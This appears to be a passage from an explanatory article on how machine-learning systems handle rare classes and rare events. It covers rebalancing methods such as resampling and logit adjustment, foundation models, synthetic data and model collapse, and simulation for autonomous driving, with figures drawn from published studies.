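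Researchers usually test methods for imbalanced data by training a model on a few common classes and many rare ones, then giving every class equal weight in the score. The ImageNet-LT dataset has 115,800 training pictures of 1,000 classes, with 1,280 pictures of the most common class and 5 of the rarest. Places-LT covers 365 kinds of scene, and iNaturalist 2018 covers 8,142 species. Researchers usually call a class common if it has more than 100 training pictures and rare if it has fewer than 20.

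### Resampling, reweighting and retraining the classifier

Resampling changes how often training draws each class. In Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, one formula covers the main versions:

p_j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q,

where n_j is the number of training pictures in class j and p_j is the probability of drawing that class. With q = 1, which is ordinary training, the most common ImageNet-LT class comes up 256 times as often as the rarest. With q = 1/2 it comes up 16 times as often, and with q = 0 all classes come up equally often. But repeating the same five pictures adds no information, and the model may simply memorise them.

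Reweighting samples classes at their natural frequencies but makes mistakes on rare classes count for more. Weighting each class by 1/n_j, where n_j is its number of examples, gives the rarest class 256 times the weight of the most common. Class-balanced loss is a gentler version that assumes each extra picture of a class adds less new information. It uses the weight (1 − β)/(1 − β^(n_j)), and with β = 0.999 the ratio falls from 256 to about 145.

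Kang and colleagues asked whether imbalance damages the features that a network extracts from a picture, or only the classifier, the final layer that uses those features to choose a class. They trained a network on the natural sample, froze its features and retrained only the classifier, drawing all classes equally often. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT was as follows:

| Training method | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
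|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 65.9% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Square-root sampling (q = 1/2) | 64.3% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Equal sampling (q = 0) | 61.8% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Natural sampling, then classifier retrained | 61.5% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Much of the problem was therefore in the classifier. Its weights were larger for classes with more pictures, so it chose those classes too readily. Retraining the features as well lowered overall accuracy to 46.3%.

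### Logit adjustment and the cost of a mistake

Developers can also correct the classifier's output without retraining anything. Suppose 99% of training cases belong to a common class and 1% to a rare one, and the model gives a new case a 5% chance of being rare. An ordinary classifier picks the common class. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides each predicted probability by the frequency of the class:

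common: 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

rare: 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

The adjusted rule picks the rare class because its predicted chance is five times its base rate. With these frequencies, the rule does so whenever the predicted chance exceeds 1%. The name comes from logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities. Dividing a probability by its class's frequency is the same as subtracting the logarithm of that frequency from the logit.

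Developers can build the same correction into the training loss and make it stronger or weaker. In theory, a strength of 1 is best, but in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that other strengths gave higher average accuracy across classes on most of their datasets. They point out that the theory assumes unlimited data. Combining corrections can favour rare classes too heavily. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), adding equal sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

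Logit adjustment suits a test in which every class counts equally, but it ignores harm. If plastic bags and fallen riders each made up 1% of a car's training data, the rule would treat them alike. High-stakes decisions need a rule based on costs, as in the evacuation example. If p is the chance of the rare class, the system should raise an alarm when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

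which is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Suppose a false alarm costs $500 and the common class is 99 times as frequent as the rare one. Logit adjustment then picks the rare class when its probability is above 1%. If a miss costs $5,000, the system should raise an alarm only above about 9%, so it should not raise one at 5%, although logit adjustment would pick the rare class. If a miss costs $500,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the system should raise an alarm even at 0.5%, where logit adjustment would pick the common class. The two thresholds match only when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

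The cost rule also requires probabilities that match the frequencies the system will meet in use. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) describes rebalancing as preparing a model for a population in which all classes are equally common. Classes are not equally common in clinics or on roads, so developers would have to convert the model's probabilities back before comparing them with a cost threshold. In the example, a model trained on equal numbers of both classes would ideally assign an 84% probability to a case whose real probability is 5%.

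Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, saw the effect of ignoring false alarms when they compared six loss functions on models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Of the cells that the models labelled as rare types, the share labelled wrongly was highest with logit adjustment. They advise using it only where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That condition is too loose, since a miss that does twice as much harm would justify a threshold of 33%, far above the 1% in the example.

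### What CLIP changed

CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, can classify pictures without training on a dataset's own examples. It compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* that CLIP reached 67.7% accuracy this way on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT. The best result they listed for a model trained only on that dataset was 41.0%.

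This advantage partly reflects how researchers built the test. They made ImageNet-LT by discarding pictures from a balanced collection, so its "rare" classes are not necessarily rare on the web, where CLIP's training data came from. CLIP's accuracy on the rare classes was almost as high as its 69.2% on the common ones.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on the imbalanced data, using a logit-adjusted loss. When they updated all its parameters, accuracy rose to 82.2% on common classes but fell to 53.8% on rare ones. A light method that trained less than 1% as many parameters reached 81.3% on common classes and 73.4% on rare ones. Full fine-tuning had distorted the features of rare classes, so test pictures resembled the few training pictures less closely than they should. Logit adjustment can't correct this, because it assumes that pictures of a class look the same in training and testing.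 *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025), a rerun by members of the same team, again found that full fine-tuning hurt rare classes.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated why imbalance affects CLIP less than ordinary classifiers in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all the classes, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 examples included about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a picture of a rare class was often not compared with a given common class. To test this explanation, they trained ordinary classifiers on a random subset of classes at each step. The classifiers became about as robust to imbalance as a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

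More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also helped CLIP, but extreme imbalance still made it more biased. This is compatible with the log-linear trend, since a model can be less sensitive to frequency than an ordinary classifier and still need many more examples of a concept to get better at handling it.

### Do newer models still need rebalancing?

In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) tested six newer vision-language models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. These models take a picture and a written question, and reply in text. For each dataset, they chose ten common and ten rare classes, many of them pairs that look alike. In four of the datasets, each rare class had only one to five training pictures.

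In the training runs that the team tracked on fine-grained datasets, accuracy on common classes approached 100% within one pass through the data, while accuracy on rare classes fell below what it was before fine-tuning. Oversampling, which repeats pictures from rare classes until each class appears equally often, recovered some of the loss. For rare birds, it raised recall (the share of a class's pictures that the model labels correctly) from 40.8% to 57.4%.

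Rebalancing sometimes gave worse results than leaving the pretrained model unchanged. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs, the models averaged 86.4% across all classes before fine-tuning, 81.9% after it, and 83.9% after fine-tuning with oversampling. Pretraining had already covered these foods well, and a developer who tested the original model first might have left it alone. On the birds, average recall rose from 59.7% to 66.2% with fine-tuning alone and to 74.1% with fine-tuning and oversampling.

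The models had not entirely lost their ability to recognize the rare classes. During fine-tuning, Ben Baruch and colleagues included written descriptions of the classes in the question. When they switched to different descriptions for the test, average recall on the rare foods rose from 65.7% to 71.7% with no further training. Their analysis suggests that the new wording made the models rely less on what fine-tuning had added and more on what they had learned in pretraining. The new descriptions sometimes reduced accuracy on common classes.

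### Pretraining has a tail of its own

Rebalancing the fine-tuning data does not correct gaps left by pretraining. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP models. They could not inspect the pretraining data, so they estimated which classes had been scarce in it. Accuracy was lowest on classes that were scarce in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Logit adjustment largely corrected the imbalance in the fine-tuning data but hardly changed the features. When the team bypassed the classifier and labelled pictures by their nearest neighbours in feature space, logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare ImageNet-LT classes only from 66.1% to 66.4%.

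The same study found that three versions of CLIP identified only about 2–6% of iNaturalist species correctly without fine-tuning. They did about equally badly on species with many training pictures in iNaturalist and species with few, so most of these species seem to be uncommon in CLIP's pretraining data. With their lightweight fine-tuning method, Shi and colleagues reached 82.2% on the species with few training pictures, compared with 74.8% for a model of similar design trained only on iNaturalist. On ImageNet-LT, the equivalent figures were 73.4% and 41.0%, so pretraining helped much less on iNaturalist, where the classes are specialised and the dataset is large.

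Medicine and industry have similar gaps:

- **Pathology.** On a noisy, imbalanced set of tissue images, a foundation model averaged 50.06% across classes, while a small model trained for the task with the foundation model's guidance reached 90.35% (*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026)).
- **Chest X-rays.** The organisers of *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare and previously unseen findings, report that both remain difficult.
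- **Industrial inspection.** Many vision-language models shrink pictures before analysing them, which can erase small defects, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026). Rebalancing cannot restore detail that never reaches the model.

Specialised pretraining can fill part of the gap. Pathology has its own foundation models, and *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) adapts them to 56 cancer subtypes using a few examples of each. A hospital or factory would still have to check that such a model covers its own rare cases.

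### How much rebalancing still adds

Rebalancing improved results on rare classes in all of these comparisons, though by very different amounts:

| Source | Models | Method | Gain on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | CLIP with light fine-tuning | Logit-adjusted loss | 24 to 28 points |
| Ben Baruch and colleagues | Recent vision-language models | Oversampling | 3 to 17 points |
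| Dong and Zhong | Single-cell foundation models | Best loss for each dataset | 6 to 9 points |
| Terven and colleagues | Conventional image networks | Retraining the classifier | 5 to 10 points |

The last row comes from Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They had already trained their networks with a loss equivalent to logit adjustment, so the gain is the further improvement from retraining the classifier.

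The largest gains from rebalancing mostly restored accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning with an ordinary loss roughly halved CLIP's accuracy on rare ImageNet-LT classes, to 33.7%. Logit adjustment raised this to 61.7%, still below the original level, and lowered accuracy on common classes by 5 points. Some better starting points for the classifier brought accuracy on rare classes above the original level, and CLIP's own text descriptions of the classes worked best. Pretraining and rebalancing therefore work best together, though a developer who skips fine-tuning avoids this drop in accuracy.

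Some newer systems learn from examples in their input instead of updating their parameters. For these systems, resampling means choosing which examples to include, as *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) describes for credit risk models.

Rebalancing also needs enough examples. Among the rare cell types that Dong and Zhong's models could learn, those with the fewest training cells gained most from a better loss. But with all six losses, the models could barely recognise two types that had only three training cells each. A simple classifier trained on the models' features did somewhat better, so the features held some usable information. However, it was trained on labelled test cells, 34 of one type and 82 of the other, which a developer with three examples would not have. For such types, Dong and Zhong recommend collecting more data or letting the system decline to answer.

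## Can synthetic data stand in for rare cases?

Developers who have only three examples of a rare class can also try to generate more. Synthetic data are training examples produced by a model or program rather than recorded from the world. A generator can produce them cheaply and in any quantity, but one trained on few rare cases tends to leave such cases out. If later models train on its output, more rare cases can disappear with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

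### How copying loses rare items

Suppose an item makes up 1 in 1,000 of the real data and a developer collects 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them contains the item is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%.

An item that occurs on average once in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model that learns only from a sample without the item cannot restore it, because it has no evidence that the item exists. If the item appears once, the model may reproduce it at the right rate, but the next 1,000 examples again have a 37% chance of missing it. When each new model learns only from the previous model's output, the chance that the item has disappeared is 53% after the second sample, 73% after the fifth and 84% after the tenth. An item ten times as common is almost certain to be in the first sample, but it still has an 18% chance of disappearing by the tenth.

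Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in the tail of the data, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. If each generation trains only on samples from the one before it, even a model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample perfectly will eventually produce only a single item.

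"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with a small language model, OPT-125m. The first model trained on encyclopedia text and then wrote a continuation of every passage. The next model trained only on those continuations, and the process was repeated for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 34 to between 54 and 62. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

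Part of the damage could have come from the team's use of beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent common content even when the model is perfect. But Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a similar experiment with random sampling and no human-written prompts. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, and 41% of the rare words disappeared from the training text.

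### What a cut-off tail does to learning

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what happens when Hutter's memorising learner trains on generated data that contain only the k most common kinds of item. Leaving out constant factors, its error after T generated examples is

E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

The first term is the learning curve from before. The second term does not depend on T, so generating more data cannot reduce it. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, progress stops at roughly k^β, or 32,000 examples. The kinds beyond the thousandth make up about 2.4% of everything that happens, and the learner still fails on all of them after a billion generated examples.

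The cut-off appears even if nobody intends it. The T₀ real examples used to train a generator mostly cover the kinds down to rank T₀^(1/β), so generating many more than T₀ examples adds almost nothing for this learner. Each further round of copying adds another error of about the same size.

Mixing in some real data eventually restores progress. If 2% of the examples are real, the error in this example stays level until the learner has about 1.6 million examples and then falls again. From that point, it falls as it would if the learner had only the real 2%, so the synthetic 98% doesn't help it learn the tail. In a test with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the collapse.

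To keep the error from levelling off, the real data must also start where the generated data stop. Dohmatob and colleagues call real examples from much deeper in the tail worthless because they leave a gap. That judgment is too harsh for safety, since such examples can still reduce the error. If a developer in the example above bought real data on every kind beyond the 4,000th, the remaining error would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, and those kinds may include the most harmful ones.

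The formula also implies that synthetic data can help when a developer has few real examples and the generator has learned from much more data. A developer with only 500 real examples is far below the 32,000 at which progress stops, so the generator's output can still improve the model a lot.

### How sampling settings trim the tail

Developers often change a language model's probabilities before it picks a token. The temperature setting τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, nothing changes. If the model has two options with probabilities of 99% and 1%, setting τ to 0.5 lowers the rarer option's probability to about 0.01%. If a second model learns that frequency exactly and generates at the same temperature, the probability drops to about one in 100 million.

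Applying a temperature τ to a whole Zipf distribution changes its exponent from β to β/τ. With β = 1.25, a mild setting of τ = 0.8 reduces the combined share of the kinds of cases ranked below 100th in frequency from 27% to about 6%.

Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to p and removes the rest. With p = 0.95, the 1% option would disappear. Developers use these settings because they make individual answers more reliable, but they are a poor choice for generating training data about rare events.

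Filtering the output can do similar damage. Le kept only the half of the generated text that the model rated most likely. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In a simpler model, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but made predictions of real text worse, because it also kept mistakes, which the model can rate as just as unlikely as rare words.

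### Does keeping the real data solve the problem?

In the most alarming experiments, each model's output replaces the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data are more likely to accumulate, since old data stay online when new models come out. They trained small language models on children's stories, and in each round either replaced the existing stories with generated ones or added the generated ones to them. Average error rose with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Models trained on replaced data still got worse even when the fully synthetic set was as large as the accumulated one, so dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference.

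A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch is a shrinking share of the data, and round i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

This result concerns average error, which can hide the loss of rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this in their test on pictures of faces. With accumulation, the model still varied major features such as gender, but it seemed to stop generating glasses and other accessories, even though the original photographs, including those of people with glasses, were still in its training data.

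Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, which explains some of the disagreement. One team may report collapse because error increased at all, while another sees none in the same graph because the error levelled off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error under realistic conditions, but they do expect models to lose some real tail data, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

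Rare cases can disappear from synthetic data early, even when full collapse would take a very long time. In the simplest copying model, the time until only one item remains grows with the size of the dataset, and by one calculation trillions of generations of models could pass first. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also found that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions with many samples. However, an item expected to appear once in the whole dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the next copy, whether the dataset holds a thousand examples or a trillion.

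Le measured the tail directly, using a simple word-prediction model and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and each later generation trained on a mixture of fresh text from the book and text from the previous model:

| Training text for each generation | Rare words still present after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% |
| 10% fresh | 49% |
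| 30% fresh | 75% |
| 50% fresh | 86% |
| All earlier text kept, synthetic text added | 100% |

Random sampling alone predicted the losses in the first four rows to within one percentage point, so the model's own errors hardly mattered. In any one generation, the fresh 10% of the data contained only 15% of the rare words, but the total share of rare words present stayed at 49% because many survived several rounds of copying before they disappeared.

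The method in the last row never deletes a word, so its 100% is guaranteed and does not show that the model can still use every word. A word that no model ever reproduced would fall to a thirteenth of its original share of the text, and the missing glasses show that a model can leave out details that are still in its training data.

A category can also appear to survive while its typical members disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. They attribute this to disturbances in the generated data, which push other items into the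 "bag" category and scatter the real bags. Generated medical images could have the same problem, and counting labels would not reveal it. An automatic classifier might label the intended number of scans as a rare tumour type even if few of them showed its characteristic features.

### Generating rare cases on purpose

These experiments mostly let generators copy whatever they had learned. Developers can instead decide which rare cases they need and give the generator facts about them. RaDaR, the diagnostic model that helped physicians in a randomised trial, is a good example. Chen and colleagues supplemented its 49,170 published training cases with 104,666 synthetic ones based on Orphanet, a database that lists the known features of rare diseases and roughly how often each occurs. For each case:

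1. A program picks up to three of the disease's frequent features as the core of the case.
2. It adds other features at random, with the more frequent ones more likely to appear.
3. It makes a few features vaguer, swaps some for features of similar diseases and may drop others, to imitate real medical notes.
4. GPT-4o writes the case from these features without being told the disease, so that it does not fall back on a textbook description.
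5. GPT-4o then receives the disease's name and corrects anything unreasonable.

*Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes two risks. Generated examples that follow past records closely may only repeat the few known cases, while more varied ones may be impossible in reality. The procedure is meant to balance these risks. Its random features add variety, and the database and the final correction limit that variety.

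Chen and colleagues used a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, to test whether the synthetic cases helped. Adding them to the real cases helped most for diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.31 percentage points. Real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic cases raised this to about 33%.

A model trained only on synthetic cases reached 39.08%, compared with 37.58% for one trained only on real cases. But the synthetic set was about twice as large and covered many diseases that the real set lacked, so the result does not show that a synthetic case is worth as much as a real one. The synthetic-only model also improved on diseases for which Orphanet had no features to build cases from. Some of the benefit must therefore come from general practice at diagnosis rather than new facts about particular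 diseases.

Accuracy kept rising as the team increased the number of synthetic cases per disease, n, from 1 to 30. On published cases, accuracy grew in proportion to n^0.082, so doubling n raises it by about 6% of its current value, for example from 37% to 39%. On hospital records the exponent was 0.056, with a wide margin of error, so doubling n raises accuracy by a relative 4% or so. The trend may not continue far beyond 30, because every case for a disease draws on the same database entry. Once the model has learned that entry, further cases can add only new wording and new combinations of the same features.

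### Where the new information comes from

RaDaR's results are compatible with the research on collapse because its synthetic cases contained information that its real cases lacked. Orphanet supplied facts about diseases, and larger language models supplied the writing and examples of diagnostic reasoning. Le notes that the successful remedies for collapse also bring in information from outside the loop, such as fresh data, the original data or a check on whether the output is correct. Physical rules can also provide outside information, as when a climate model simulates a heatwave that nobody has recorded.

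Experts add information to synthetic data by checking it, even if they create no examples themselves. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images of a rare tumour and only 200 are correct. A pathologist who accepts 90% of the correct images and rejects 90% of the wrong ones would keep 180 correct and 80 wrong, raising the share of correct images from 20% to 69%. The generator's own confidence scores can't replace this check, because it may assign high confidence to its wrong images. The check is also limited by the pathologist's knowledge, since nobody can confirm a feature of the tumour that medicine has not yet recognised.

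Outside information can also go out of date. Le trained successive language models on statements about where 2,000 invented people lived, with 30% fresh text in each generation. When 40% of the people moved between generations, models that kept their predecessors' weights gave an old address for 21% of them. Models that started from the original weights did so for 8%, but they gave fewer current addresses. A developer who generates cases from an old medical guideline or traffic rule would similarly train the model to give the old answer, and generating more cases would only reinforce it.

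The nearly 2,000 rare diseases missing from RaDaR's training data lack even an outdated source. A language model could write a fluent case for each, but it would have to guess the symptoms, and RaDaR would learn those guesses as facts. Doctors have to find and describe real patients before a language model can write accurate cases.

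## Can simulation prepare a system for events it has never met?

A simulator responds to the system's actions, whereas a synthetic case report stays the same whatever a doctor does with it. If a simulated car brakes late, it gets closer to the cyclist ahead, and the next camera image shows the smaller gap. A recorded clip shows only what followed the original driver's action. Simulation therefore lets a driving model practise recovering from its own mistakes, and recordings of competent drivers seldom contain such mistakes.

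Engineers can also choose how often each event occurs in simulation. Suppose a mattress falls off a truck in front of a robotaxi once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need about 48 years to collect 1,000 such events, but engineers could run 1,000 simulated versions soon after building the first. If the signal-to-noise argument is right, doubling how often the event appears in training cuts the steps needed to learn it by more than half.

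### Waymo's simulators

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three systems adapted from one foundation model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates the world around it, and the Critic scores the driving. In one training loop, the Driver learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. In another, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo trains the Driver on better alternatives and tests the change in simulation before releasing it.

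Sharing a foundation model could give all three systems the same blind spot. If the model is wrong about what deep water looks like, the Simulator may generate unrealistic floods and the Critic may approve of driving into them. Real driving provides a check on such errors, and Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace its driverless miles. That claim benefits Waymo, because few competitors have comparable mileage, but in making it the company also admits that its own simulator has limits.

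In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which can generate scenes that its fleet has never recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version produces camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road layout and road users, or describe a scene in words. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

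General video adds information that driving logs lack, such as what an elephant looks like, but the announcement reports no measured improvement in driving. One demonstration shows a flooded suburban street. Two months later, a Waymo car detected deep water on a real road and kept going. Waymo did not report whether its software had trained on such scenes, but being able to simulate a hazard does not guarantee that the car will respond to it correctly.

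### A measured gain from videos of rare events

Many videos of rare events come from a single dashcam, but driving models often need footage from several synchronised cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing views. It estimates the car's path from the front video, works out where each missing camera would have pointed, and fills in what that camera would have recorded. The system makes more recordings of real rare events usable, but it does not create new events.

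The team fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an open driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it on 53 long-tail events in a simulator called AlpaSim:

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random stretches of driving | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

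Generated views worked almost as well as real ones. But the random driving alone produced about 85% of the improvement in score from 0.534 to 0.748. The collision rates also seem to come from only 17 or 18 cases, since the published percentages fit those totals. If so, 11.1% means two collisions, and the drop to zero could easily be due to chance.

The starting model was not strong either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that its open-source driving model, which has only 68 million parameters and was trained in under a day, beat Alpamayo in the same simulator.

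Extra rare cases helped only when they resembled the ones in the test. Adding rare events from a Waymo dataset left the model's average score at 0.748. The model got better with uncommon vehicles, but its score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The NVIDIA data included 62 examples of workers or police officers directing traffic, while the Waymo data included none.

### Scenario boosting

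Mobileye's approach, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting, changes what training tries to minimise. Let p_s be the frequency of scenario s, and L(s) the model's average loss over many variations of it. Ordinary training minimises

average loss = Σ p_s · L(s),

while scenario boosting minimises

worst-scenario loss = the largest L(s) among all the scenarios that someone can name.

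Suppose 1 in 10,000 scenes contains a partly hidden pedestrian, and a model makes errors in 40% of those scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. One update would reduce the error rate in ordinary scenes to 0.9%, and another would reduce the rate in scenes with a hidden pedestrian to 5%. The first would lower the average error rate by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by only 0.0035. A developer who minimises average loss would choose the first update, and one who uses scenario boosting would choose the second.

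The idea grew out of earlier work on reducing a model's error on its worst single example. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) described a face detector that has learned to look for an oval with eyes and so might accept a watermelon. They showed that, under certain conditions, a few rare examples are enough to correct such errors if the model learns to get every one right. But one mislabelled example can ruin the result, because training will concentrate on the wrong answer. Averaging within a scenario reduces this danger, because one wrong label among 200 variations changes the scenario's error rate by only half a percentage point.

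An AI agent called Meteor, built around a vision-language model, looks for the worst scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe how it would handle a pedestrian whom the driving model missed:

1. Meteor suggests a cause. The driving model may expect to see a head, torso and legs, and give too little weight to a person when something hides one of them.
2. It turns this hypothesis into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
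3. It searches millions of hours of driving video, which a vision-language model has already described in words and scored for rarity and visibility. If it finds too few matches, a generator can make more.
4. It tests the driving model on these scenes. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the failure as reproducible.
5. The driving model trains on the accepted scenes, and the search begins again.

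Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) adds details of the generator, Genario, which can recreate a failure at night, in snow or with the obstacle moved. The company's posts give no accuracy figures from before and after this process, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

The objective is also flawed because the scenario with the largest loss may be impossible to fix. No camera can see a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, so the loss there will stay high and training could keep returning to it. The formula doesn't include severity either. Developers could subtract the unavoidable loss and multiply the rest by the likely harm, but they would have to estimate both.

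### Generators that leave out the crash

A generator trained on ordinary driving learns from many near misses and almost no collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examined how this affects driving world models, which generate video of what will happen next. It tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 scenes that had ended in real crashes. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of the scenes and GEM in only 12%. In many of the other videos, the car left the path it was supposed to follow, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A car that used such a model to compare manoeuvres could rate a deadly one as safe.

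The research team trained a third model on real accident videos as well as routine driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also wrongly generated a collision in 8% of safe clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models.

The team also moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real van driven by a human, and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to the right choice at every moment tested, while Vista did so at 30% of them. The team ran only six trials, all at low speed, and neither model controlled the van. As with RaDaR's synthetic cases, the improvement depended on outside information, here footage of real crashes.

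Recorded starting scenes can also limit a simulator. Many methods take a recorded scene and make the other road users behave more dangerously. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the segments in a large Waymo dataset, and that 30.39% of the starting frames have no other road user within 10 metres. Such scenes offer little chance of a conflict. Their method instead generates new starting scenes and uses simulator results to learn which are likely to become dangerous for a particular driving model.

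### From the simulator to the road

Even a well-chosen scenario can give the wrong result if the simulated car or its sensors differ from the real ones. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes two such differences for a model trained in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In the simulator, the model receives a complete overhead map of its surroundings, which a real car must build from its sensor data. The same steering command also moves a real car differently because of its wheelbase, tyres and control delays.

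*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, explains that simulators can err in either direction. A simulator that is too easy hides real failures, and one with unrealistic faults leads engineers to work on problems that do not exist on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Realistic images alone are weak evidence that a simulated safety test will give the right result.

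*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared matching tests in simulation and with a small physical car indoors. Differences between simulated and real sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Inserting virtual obstacles into real camera images reproduced real failures better than full simulation did. Developers could use this method to test dangerous events, since the car can hit a virtual pedestrian without hurting anyone, but a small indoor car is a limited guide to traffic.

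Simulation can be accurate for ordinary driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) replayed two seconds of a real drive, simulated the next eight, and found a high correlation between simulated and real results on measures such as the distance to the nearest road user. The events included intersections, bends and stops. For a rare event, engineers have few or no real drives to compare with, so it is hard to check the simulator in the cases where they most need to. Weather forecasting also gives reason for caution, because FourCastNet's failure on the strongest cyclones could not be predicted from its normal accuracy.

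Practice on one set of simulated events does not fully prepare a model for others, even in the same simulator. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested driving models on 17 new classes of scenario, and their success rate fell by 22.8% on average. According to *BLUE* (2026), which used the same test, each new route is paired with a familiar one that has the same road and traffic. The drop therefore comes from the new element, such as an animal crossing or a completely blocked road.

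### Can developers list the whole tail?

A simulator can include a scenario only if an engineer or an AI agent has thought of it, or someone has filmed something similar. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail of rare events huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, because ordinary things combine in so many ways and the right response can depend on local habits. In some places, for example, people reserve parking spaces with chairs, or students run across a busy road just before a class starts.

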